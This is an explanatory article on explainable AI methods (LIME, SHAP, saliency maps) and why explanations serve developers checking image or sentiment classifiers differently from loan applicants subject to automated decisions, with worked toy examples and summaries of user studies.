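# Why people told of a decision about their lives need different explanations from people checking an image or sentiment classifier

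## Two situations in which a model's output is explained

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, a field of computer science, build methods for showing people why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. They developed and tested most of these methods on tasks such as naming the animal in a photograph or deciding whether a product review is favourable. Banks, employers and public agencies use similar systems to make decisions about people. Those people also want explanations, but their position is very different because the decisions affect their own lives.

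A developer is testing a program that tells wolves from huskies. The program labels a photograph of an animal in the snow "wolf", but he can see that the animal is a husky. He knows the label is wrong before he reads any explanation, so he wants the explanation to show what in the picture led to it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built this program for *Why Should I Trust You?* and deliberately trained it badly. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the program learned to detect snow.

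In the second situation, a woman who has applied for a loan gets a letter from the bank saying that its evaluation software has rejected her application. The letter may not give a reason. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, wrote letters of this sort for an experiment, and in one of them the entire explanation is "due to insufficient monthly income". The applicant knows her income but cannot tell whether it is insufficient, and the letter includes nothing she can check the explanation against, whereas the developer has the photograph.

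### Model, feature, label and score

A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output. Each input is a feature, and the thing the model predicts is a label. Google teaches these terms to beginners with the example of a spam filter. Its features include the words in an email, the sender's address and the time of day, and its label is "spam" or "not spam". For a photograph, each patch of the image can be a feature. For a loan, the features are facts about the applicant and her request.

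Developers usually train a model on many correctly labeled examples instead of writing its rule by hand. A training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit those examples. The word "label" can therefore mean either the answer a person attached to an old example or the answer the model predicts for a new one. The two labels differ for the husky photograph, and anyone who knows dogs can see that. A task of this kind is checkable, meaning that the reader can independently establish whether an output is right.

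Many models compute a number, called the score, and then use a threshold to turn it into a label. A spam filter, for example, labels an email "spam" if its score is above the threshold and "not spam" if it is below. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* stresses that a human chooses the threshold and that it isn't learned in training. In its example, a patient's score for some disease is 0.95, and the system diagnoses the disease because the threshold is 0.94. A year later, engineers have raised the threshold to 0.97, so the system no longer diagnoses the disease even though the patient's score is still 0.95.

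The same holds for the loan. A refusal rests on a number that the model computed and on a cut-off that somebody at the bank picked, and an account of the number alone is only part of an account of the refusal. (The most common kind of explanation, feature attribution, is an account of the number: it assigns each feature a figure for how far that feature pushed the score up or down.)

### Users and decision subjects

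A user consults a model's output and may follow it or ignore it, as a loan officer does with a risk score. The developer checking the husky image is in much the same position, although he wants to repair the model rather than act on its output. A decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as the loan applicant.

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) divide the roles more finely, separating operators, who give the system its inputs and receive its outputs, from executors, who make the decision. In their loan scenario, the employee who deals with customers is the operator, and the executors are the more senior staff who decided how the lender acts on a score. The employee may therefore only be passing the result along. The applicant is a decision-subject, their term for someone the executor's decision affects. One person can also hold all three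 roles. A driver who asks a phone for a route operates the app, decides whether to take its advice, and lives with the result, so most of the differences between a user and a decision-subject disappear.

The related term "data subject" has a broader meaning in European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation, in Chapter I, *General provisions*, defines a data subject as an identified or identifiable natural person to whom information relates. This includes the loan applicant, but also everyone else on whom the bank keeps a file. Tomsett and colleagues use "data-subjects" for a different group, the people whose records were used to train the model.

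People in different roles have different questions about the same model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bank's lending model. The loan officer wants to know whether a recommendation to approve "Alice" is sound, and it helps him to see earlier applicants who resembled her and also got loans. Those examples don't help "Bob", whom the bank has turned down. He wants to know why he was rejected and which few things he could change. A bank executive wants to know whether the model relies on sensible factors overall.

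Their interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a lender may prefer that an applicant not fully understand its system, for fear that she will game it. Designers can overlook the decision subject without meaning to. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes a hospital system that raises an alert that a patient is at high risk. The design team naturally shapes the explanation around the clinician who must respond, and the patient, whom the decision affects most, may get no explanation.

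### What "passively received" means

The developer chose the photograph. He can close the window, run the program on another picture, or abandon the system, and none of these choices harms the husky in the photograph. The applicant passively receives her output, in that she did not consult the system, cannot set its answer aside, and usually learns of it afterwards.

She filled in the form and may well contest the result, but she was asking for money and did not ask a model to assess her. Langer and Valera similarly write that users can ignore a system's output, while the people it evaluates are subject to it. They add that those people often have little control over whether, and how far, a system evaluates them, even though European law in principle requires a way out of fully automated evaluation. They also say that those people tend to have less experience of such systems and no means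 of looking inside them.

A person learns of an adverse decision, one that refuses or takes away something she wanted, after it has been made, through a notice that may be a letter, a message or a screen. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule on credit notices, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, which gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. For most consumer loans, a refusal must be in writing. The applicant legally counts as notified once the lender mails the notice to her last known address, even if she hasn't opened it. The sample letter for lenders that use scoring, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, states that the applicant's information "did not score a sufficient number of points" and then lists reasons such as "type of occupation".

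Some applicants see a refusal on a website within seconds, while other people never learn that a decision was made about them. For example, Tomsett and colleagues count a person browsing the web as a decision subject because an automated auction determines which advertisement that person sees. Few people who miss an advertisement know that they missed it.

### An invented lender

Real credit models are long and often secret, so a small invented one is more useful for working through examples. The lender looks at four features and adds up points:

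points = 10 for every €10,000 of yearly income, minus 15 for every missed payment, minus 5 for every €10,000 requested, plus 2 for every year at the current address.

Approval needs 20 points. The applicant's facts are these:

| Feature | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | €30,000 | +30 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −15 |
| Amount requested | €20,000 | −10 |
| Years at current address | 6 | +12 |
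| Total | | 17 |

She has 17 points, three short of the threshold, and the lender refuses her.

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, now publishes a score with the same basic structure as this toy example. It has twelve criteria, each worth a number of points that consumers can add up themselves, on a scale from 100 to 999. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, it was introduced on March 17, 2026 and replaced a calculation that used about 250 pieces of data. One criterion is how long the consumer has lived at their current address. SCHUFA awards nothing for the first seven months, 63 points at ten years, and the maximum of 94 from twenty years on. SCHUFA doesn't grant or refuse loans itself; banks consult its score together with other data. The invented lender's other features are ordinary too. The checklist of reasons in the CFPB's first sample form includes income too low for the amount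 requested, delinquent credit obligations and length of residence.

The toy model is simpler than most because its points just add. A year at the same address is worth 2 points, whatever else is on the form. In a more complicated model, the value of that year might depend on the applicant's income or on how much she wants to borrow. Somebody would then have to estimate each feature's share of the score instead of reading it from a column of points.

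Even after seeing the full column, the applicant might ask why an address should count at all. SCHUFA gives a statistical reason for its own score, which is that people who have lived only a short time at an address are more likely to have payment difficulties. That describes a large group of past customers, and the applicant may reasonably feel that it has little to do with her.

### What the applicant may want from the letter

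Tomsett and colleagues suppose that a decision subject wants an explanation out of curiosity, or to challenge or change the decision. She may also want one because of how she feels the lender treated her.

She may want to understand the decision by learning which facts counted for and against her, and how heavily. She may want to judge whether it was fair, for instance whether one missed payment should cancel out half of what her income contributed in her favor. She may want to know what to do next. A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the lender to approve her, seems the natural thing to send for this purpose. She may want to object, perhaps because the missed payment was the bank's own error or because she thinks no lender should use a person's address this way.

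One explanation may not serve all of these purposes. The table above almost completely meets the wish to understand. It also helps her start working out what to do next, since she can see that she is three points short. It does not show whether the decision was fair. If the missed payment never happened, the points are added correctly but one entry is false. She would then need to know where that entry came from and whom to write to, which more detail about the points would not tell her.

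### A difference of degree

Many real cases fall between the husky and the loan. When a model classifies a scan as showing a tumour, the stakes for the patient are at least as high as in any loan application, and the patient did not ask for the model's output. Yet a laboratory can often check the answer later by examining tissue that a surgeon removes. Google's glossary includes a table of results for an imaginary tumour classifier that caught 18 of 19 tumours and raised 6 false alarms among 458 healthy cases. Filling in such a table requires finding out whether each patient actually had a tumour.

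The roles are also hard to separate in medicine. A doctor can overrule the model, which makes the doctor a user, but the patient normally has the final say on treatment, a power over the decision that the loan applicant lacks. Tomsett and colleagues report that they disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor.

Image and sentiment labels are not always easy to check. For example, it is unclear whether "well, that was certainly a film" is a positive review. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) counts sentiment analysis, the task of labelling the tone of a text, among the subjective tasks, where people of different backgrounds give different answers and a single "true" label chosen by majority vote can mislead. For the related task of naming the emotion in a text, it cites a well-known dataset whose annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 27%, where 0 is the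 agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) finds some disagreement in most labelling tasks, including seemingly objective ones. It places tasks on a spectrum, from those where disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear instructions and can be resolved by fixing the mistake, to those where it comes from people's own beliefs and experience and there may be no mistake to fix.

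So a reader of a sentiment label, like the applicant, may be unable to settle whether it is right. Unlike the applicant, she can ignore it, but that is because of her situation, not the model. If an employer ran the same sentiment model over its staff's emails and used the results to decide on promotions, an employee whose messages were labeled "negative" would be a decision subject, with good reason to want the same things as the loan applicant.

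## How feature attribution explains image and sentiment models

A neural network that classifies photographs or reviews sends the input through many layers of arithmetic. Unlike the invented lender, it has no column of points showing how much each part of the input contributed to the result, so feature attribution methods have to estimate those contributions.

A two-word phrase is small enough to show how. Suppose a sentiment model gives favourable text a score above zero and unfavourable text a score below zero, and that it scores the phrase "not good" and its parts like this:

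| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not good" | −2 |

Anyone who reads English can see that a negative output for "not good" is correct. Feature attribution then divides the −2 between the two words.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in the same paper as the husky program. It needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to run it. The procedure has four steps:

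1. Make thousands of altered copies of the input by leaving out parts at random. In a text the parts are words. In a photograph they are "super-pixels", connected patches of similar pixels, and the program greys out the missing ones.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. The formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
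4. Fit a linear model to the recorded scores, with one number for each word or patch plus a constant. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, and a cap on the number of features (ten, for instance) keeps the result readable.

The numbers from the last step are the explanation. "Not good" has only four possible copies. Suppose the whole phrase has a weight of 1, each single word ½ and the blank ¼. The best fit then gives "not" −3 and "good" 0, with a constant of 1⅓. "Good" adds 2 points when it stands alone and takes away 1 point when it follows "not", but with these weights the two effects cancel, so the word appears to do nothing. The fitted model also slightly misses the score of the phrase it is supposed to explain, giving 1⅓ − 3 = −1⅔ rather than −2.

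LIME's approximation of a model can be slightly wrong and still identify the right words. To check this, Ribeiro and colleagues used book and DVD reviews to train models that relied on at most ten words for any one prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. It does less well when the reason for a prediction is not one of the parts it can remove from the input. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no patch accounts for the label.

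### The Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the score. The method adds the words one at a time, measures how much each changes the score, and averages each word's change over every possible order.

"Not good" has two orders. If "not" comes first, it moves the score from 0 to −1, and "good" then moves it from −1 to −2. If "good" comes first, it moves the score from 0 to +2, and "not" then moves it from +2 to −2. The averages are:

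"good" = (−1 + 2) / 2 = +0.5

"not" = (−1 − 4) / 2 = −2.5

They add up to exactly −2. For any number of features, the general formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's score when it receives only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in score when i joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. Ten words make 1,024 groups, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

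Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a general method called SHAP. They proved that, among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. LIME belongs to the same additive family, but its weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and it can break the first condition, as it did above by a third of a point. Lundberg and Lee worked out weights that fix this. For the two-word phrase, these weights force the fitted model to match the original model's output exactly on both the blank and the whole phrase, which gives +0.5 and −2.5.

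Most models cannot run with an input missing, so somebody has to decide what v(S) means, a choice the proof leaves open. SHAP uses the model's average output over inputs that share the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the Shapley value is unique only after this choice is made, and that the choice has its own consequences. The invented lender's model shows how large they can be. Because its points add, SHAP reports how far a feature's points lie above or below the average applicant's, provided the features are independent. The applicant's six years at her address earned her 12 points. If the average applicant had been at the same address for ten years, which earns 20 points, SHAP would give that feature −8. Both numbers are correct, but the 12 is measured from zero and the −8 from the average applicant.

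Researchers still start from this framework. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), for example, restates the three conditions and calls Shapley values "a convincing candidate" for explaining single predictions.

### Saliency maps

Leaving out pixels one group at a time is slow when a photograph has many thousands of them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient instead. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score for a class such as "wolf" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. A saliency map shows the size of these rates as a picture, with the largest drawn brightest. The maps located objects well enough for the researchers to use them as a starting point for cutting an object out of its background, without training a separate model for that task.

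A gradient describes only tiny changes, and raw maps tend to be noisy, so researchers developed variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation drops negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives crisp maps.

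### What the reader adds

A highlighted word or patch explains a prediction very incompletely. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a film review that first praises Steve Martin as a comedian, then says the film contains none of what makes him funny. A neural network classified the review as positive, and the words that contributed most to that prediction were "funniest" and "hilarious".

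An English speaker sees at once that the model went wrong because the praise was for the actor, not the film. The highlights do not show this. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that highlighted words are evidence but do not by themselves explain anything, because they do not show how the evidence leads to the label. The reader supplies that connection from her own knowledge of how reviews work. She can do so because sentiment analysis is what Tan calls an emulation task, in which the model learns to imitate a judgment that people can already make.

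Likewise, a reader who sees attributions of −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good" can judge the output because she knows what "not good" means, and the reasons because she knows how "not" changes the word after it.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues built their faulty husky program to find out whether people would notice the fault. They showed ten of the program's predictions to 27 graduate students with at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the program had called one husky in the snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the program to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

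| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the program | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is the textbook example of an explanation exposing a bad cue, and the change is large. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the researchers had planted a single fault that was visible in the pictures, and anyone could tell that snow is not part of a wolf. Nearly half of the students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. All the students looked at the pictures twice, so the second look may account for some of the improvement.

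Explanations were less helpful in a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they had help from a biased model that came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This may be partly because clinicians cannot settle a difficult diagnosis at a glance, the way the students could tell which animal was a husky.

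### Predicting what a model will do

If an explanation conveys how a model works, someone who reads it should be able to predict the model's behaviour. Researchers call this simulatability.

Nguyen first tested attributions automatically, by deleting words from movie reviews in order of their supposed importance until a neural network's classification changed. LIME, gradients, and a method that removes one word at a time and measures the effect each required deleting 6 to 7% of the words, compared with 68% for random deletion. So the attributions identified words that the network depended on. Crowd workers then saw texts with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's classification, whether or not that classification was correct. Their accuracy correlated only moderately with the deletion scores.

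A worker in a study of this kind can sometimes guess the network's output from the explanation without understanding the network. If all the highlighted words are words of praise, the output was presumably "positive". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to prevent this. The 32 participants, undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. In one version, a participant studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new examples, studied the first 16 again with explanations added, and predicted the new ones again. In the other version, the participant saw an input and its output and predicted the model's output for an edited copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original. The model was wrong as often as it was right, so knowing the true label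 did not help participants predict its output.

One task used excerpts from movie reviews. The other used a table of facts about individuals, from which the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The results for LIME were:

| | Average accuracy without explanations | Change with LIME | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 62.67% | +0.99 points | .834 |
| Facts about individuals | 70.74% | +11.25 points | .014 |

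LIME clearly helped with the table but had no detectable effect with the reviews. The margin of error was almost ten points either way, so a useful effect on reviews remains possible. In one failure, the model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive, then switched to negative when three words changed. LIME had listed all three words, but with weights so close to zero that a reader would not have expected them to matter.

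Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people predicted the model's output better after explanations they had rated highly. This makes satisfaction a doubtful measure of understanding, even among people who can check the label.

The one clear gain came on data that resemble a loan form more than a review. But the participants were students who had many examples to study as they tried to predict a model's outputs, and the model had not decided anything about them. *ALMANACS* (2023) later applied the same kind of test to language models. It measures how much explanations help to predict a model's yes-or-no answers, using test questions that differ from the ones explained so that filling in between known answers is not enough.

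### Correcting a model's mistakes

A user of a sentiment model has a more practical interest than prediction. She wants to know when to overrule it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied this with 1,626 participants. (Gagan Bansal, a lead author, is not the Mohit Bansal of the previous experiment.)

Some earlier studies reported benefits from explanations in tasks where the model alone did better than people using its help. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. They would have done better by always agreeing with the model, so this kind of experiment cannot show that explanations help people catch errors.

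Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged the tone of beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which for the reviews were highlighted words. On every task, people and the model together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing confidence alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains from correct advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly cancelled out.

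These participants could have read the whole review and judged it unaided. The researchers suggest that some may have stopped at a highlighted opening sentence and missed a negative ending. In a pilot study, bad advice swayed people less when the highlights also marked words that supported the opposite answer. People who can check an output do not always do so, and a persuasive highlight may discourage them from checking.

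### Maps that ignore the model

People can see whether a bright area in a saliency map lies on the bird in the photograph, and for years such checks were much of the evidence that the maps worked. These checks can show that a map is plausible, but not how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it represents what produced the output.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output, and redrew the saliency map after each step. If a map depends on what the network learned, this should change it drastically. The plain gradient map did change, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed practically the same, even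 after all the weights had been replaced.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the wrong answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative numbers lost its relation to the original almost immediately.

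How much this counts against a method depends on the images, because a faithful map and a mere outline can look alike when a photograph contains only one object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label only one of them. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the correct object and passed. Weight randomisation has nevertheless become a routine precaution. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to its own image model and reports little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. A method that fails the test is useless for debugging, but passing does not rule out that it may mislead in other ways.

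### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from −2 to −1, yet the word's Shapley value is +0.5, which wrongly suggests that the word raises the phrase's score. The value is positive because the calculation includes the order in which "good" appears without "not", even though the phrase contains both words.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of mismatch can be arbitrarily bad for methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. First, the numbers assigned to the features must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline of reference inputs. Second, if the features do not interact, each must get the number it would get on its own.

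If the family of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for every combination of a feature's attribution and the output's response to small changes in that feature, some model in the family has both. This is because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline, and changing the model there need not affect its behaviour close to the input. One model's output may therefore rise with a feature while another's falls, even though both give the feature the same attribution. A person who has only the attribution can do no better than guess which model she is dealing with.

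Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how models trained on real data behave. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They tested whether an attribution shows if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing nearly every time. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was much better than chance on the images.

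This result does not apply to linear models, so it does not affect the invented lender's column of points. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, but a patch of snow contains thousands of pixels, so the experiments have little bearing on whether LIME's patches can expose a husky program. In a similar result, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature fails even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that one number per group of features can succeed. For the phrase above, this would mean giving "not good" a single −2.

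Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the cruder approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with the relevant feature changed. By their calculation, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. A developer can do that in an afternoon, but a loan applicant has no model to run, and a list of attributions would not tell her which features she can change.

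### Repairing the model

DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the early work on explaining models, named end users as its audience. But Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the methods have mostly helped developers with debugging, and that even developers are not well served. One difficulty they raise is that attributions often highlight "suppressor" features, which have no statistical relation to the label but help the model correct for something else. Suppose a model that identifies animals uses the brightness of the sky to adjust for the lighting on an animal's coat. A faithful attribution would highlight the sky, even though it has no bearing on the species. A developer can experiment until she understands why, but most other readers would be puzzled.

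When a misleading cue is obvious, even a non-expert can fix the model quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects.

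The researchers then showed the classifier's explanations to crowd workers with no background in machine learning. Ten workers each marked words the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. Five new workers did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and the researchers repeated the process once more. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds leading to each final classifier took about 11 minutes. With the better of two ways of choosing which posts to show, the workers removed about 200 words over those three rounds, and the classifiers became much more accurate on the web pages, which no worker had seen.

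The workers could do this because they already knew which words relate to religion, and because the researchers changed the model whenever a worker objected to a word.

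## What changes when the reader cannot check the answer and is its subject

Unlike the crowd workers who repaired the religion classifier, a loan applicant who learns that her address counted against her cannot tell whether it should have, because she does not know how well people who have recently moved repay their loans. The bank is also not asking her for corrections.

### Where the right answer comes from

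Whether a reader can check a label depends a good deal on where the correct label comes from. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments on people who make decisions with a model's help, and separates emulation tasks from discovery tasks on this basis. In an emulation task, such as naming the animal in a photograph, human judgment supplies the correct label, so a model can at best match it. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again or whether a borrower will repay, the correct label comes from a process outside human judgment.

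Expertise does not let people check every answer. Doctors can say whether a heart rate is abnormal because they apply a standard that doctors set. But which treatment will work best for a cancer patient depends on biology, and no amount of training lets a doctor tell by looking.

Lai and colleagues count loan repayment as an objective matter, "at least in hindsight". But a rejected applicant has no loan to repay or default on, so nobody will find out whether refusing her was a mistake. The bank can measure how often its model was right about the people it approved and can make estimates about the rest, but those figures describe groups rather than individual applicants.

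Some decisions about people rest on emulation. A company might train a model on its managers' past choices of whom to interview. The managers' judgment then supplies the labels, but this doesn't help a rejected candidate who disputes that judgment, as she may. A reader can therefore check an emulation task only if she shares the judgment that the model imitates.

Lai and colleagues warn that results from emulation tasks may not carry over to discovery tasks. Most of the experiments they found use discovery tasks, often predicting reoffending or income. But their survey is about decision makers, so participants in these experiments mostly take the role of the judge, not the defendant.

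### What the reader has to bring

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, use the same distinction to work out when an explanation can reveal that a model is wrong. For any case X, they keep three things apart:

- f(X), the correct label
- g(X), the model's label
- z(X), the model's error, which is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match

LIME, SHAP and similar methods compute an explanation from the model g alone. Such an explanation can help a reader who has not seen the model's label guess it, which is what simulatability experiments test. A reader who has seen the label may instead want to know whether it is wrong. With a photograph, she already knows the correct label f(X), so she can compare the two labels without an explanation. With a loan, she does not know f(X), and the explanation does not supply it. The explanation comes entirely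 from the model, whose label is already its best estimate of f(X). If the explanation contained better evidence about repayment, the model could have used that evidence to improve its prediction.

Chen and colleagues prove on this basis that an explanation is no more useful than the label alone for helping a reader who knows nothing about the task detect an error. They illustrate this with an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. The alien can learn from a highlight on the word "basketball" that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but not whether the association is correct.

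People reading an explanation usually know something about the task. They may know that a feature is irrelevant, as snow is to whether an animal is a wolf, or that it should push the output the other way. This knowledge helps them spot errors, but it can also mislead them. In one collection of Chicago hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review, though most readers would have dismissed it as irrelevant. This was partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood.

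Chen and colleagues give race, when used to predict reoffending, as an example of an irrelevant feature that should make a reader suspect an error. But a feature can improve predictions and still be irrelevant in the sense that nobody should use it. The framework deals only with whether a feature improves predictions. The applicant who objects to the address question may be wrong about that and still right that a lender should not judge her by her address.

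Their experiment tests a narrower idea, that people rely on a model more when they have no knowledge of their own to check it against. The 242 participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year after seeing the person's age and education, a simulated model's prediction, and the feature that supposedly mattered most to the model. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the names of the features with "A" and "B". This group agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the names. Half of the predictions went against what most people would expect, so participants who saw the names were likely to agree less often.

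The effect of the explanation alone was smaller. Among participants who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income, 90.71% of answers agreed with an unsurprising prediction when the explanation pointed to education, and 83.57% agreed when the explanation for the same predictions pointed to age. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show whether participants caught real mistakes.

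*Beyond Technocratic XAI* rates customers and patients low in both technical and domain knowledge, and bankers and doctors high in domain knowledge. That is fair for credit in general, but a loan applicant knows more about her own affairs than anyone at the bank does, so the proof's assumption that the reader sees the same case X as the model may not hold for her. If the lender's file on her contains a mistake, an explanation that mentions a missed payment can reveal the mistake, even though it teaches her nothing about who repays loans.

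Even when an answer can be checked, its explanation may not help anyone check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a user's decisions only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. For example, if a program reports only that there is a way through a maze, she has to solve the maze to check. If the program also highlights the path, she can follow it in seconds.

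Fok and Weld sort 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. In the five cases where it did, people and the model together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, no such gain could be attributed to the explanations. Those 24 include every result for feature importance, across sentiment analysis, lending and pretrial detention. A reader verifies the tone of a review by reading the review, not the highlighted words. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, so the perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it is hard to think of anything a bank could print in a letter that would let an applicant verify its decision, as a path drawn through a maze lets a reader verify the solution.

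### What the applicant can check in a list of attributions

Suppose the invented lender uses SHAP to explain its refusal and compares her with its average applicant. That applicant earns €40,000, has missed 0.4 payments, asks for €15,000, has lived at the same address for ten years and scores 46.5 points.

| Feature | Her points | Average applicant's points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | +30 | +40 | −10 |
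| Missed payments | −15 | −6 | −9 |
| Years at current address | +12 | +20 | −8 |
| Amount requested | −10 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | 17 | 46.5 | −29.5 |

A letter would probably contain only the first and last columns. She can check that the numbers add up and compare the list with what she knows about herself. The −9 suggests that the lender has at least one missed payment on file. If she has never missed one, she has found an error that nobody could have found by studying the model. Correcting it would add 15 points, not 9, because her attribution for that feature would rise from −9 to +6.

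She cannot check the rest, because the averages come from other people's files and the lender has not told her the weights it chose, such as 15 points for a missed payment. Nothing in the list bears on whether she would have repaid the loan.

The list also makes the decision look less close than it was. Every number is negative and the total is −29.5, so her application looks hopeless, but she was three points short of approval. The total is so large because SHAP compares her score with the average applicant's, which is 26.5 points above the threshold, and doesn't use the threshold itself.

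### Robbins's case against explaining

An explanation may not be worth much to the applicant if it leaves her unable to judge the refusal. The philosopher Scott Robbins (2025) goes further in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, arguing that such explanations have no ethical value.

Robbins first asks whether anyone can verify the output independently. Looking at a picture settles whether it contains a cat, and a biopsy settles whether a mole is cancerous. In chess, winning the game vindicates a strange move. There is no such check for a hiring program that picks the "best" candidate, because even if the new employee does well, someone the program passed over might have done better. Robbins calls such outputs "ideals" and discusses a loan refusal as one.

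He argues that an explanation is ethically redundant when a test exists, because a doctor who can order a biopsy already has control over the diagnosis. He grants that the explanation may still have scientific value, since an unexpected feature could suggest something new about skin cancer. When no test exists, people must judge the considerations behind the decision, and an explanation computed afterwards is an unreliable guide to them. He compares relying on such an explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, given only the applications and the result. The outsiders might well miss a combination of innocent-looking features that stands in for race. He advises against using opaque models wherever people need to understand the decision.

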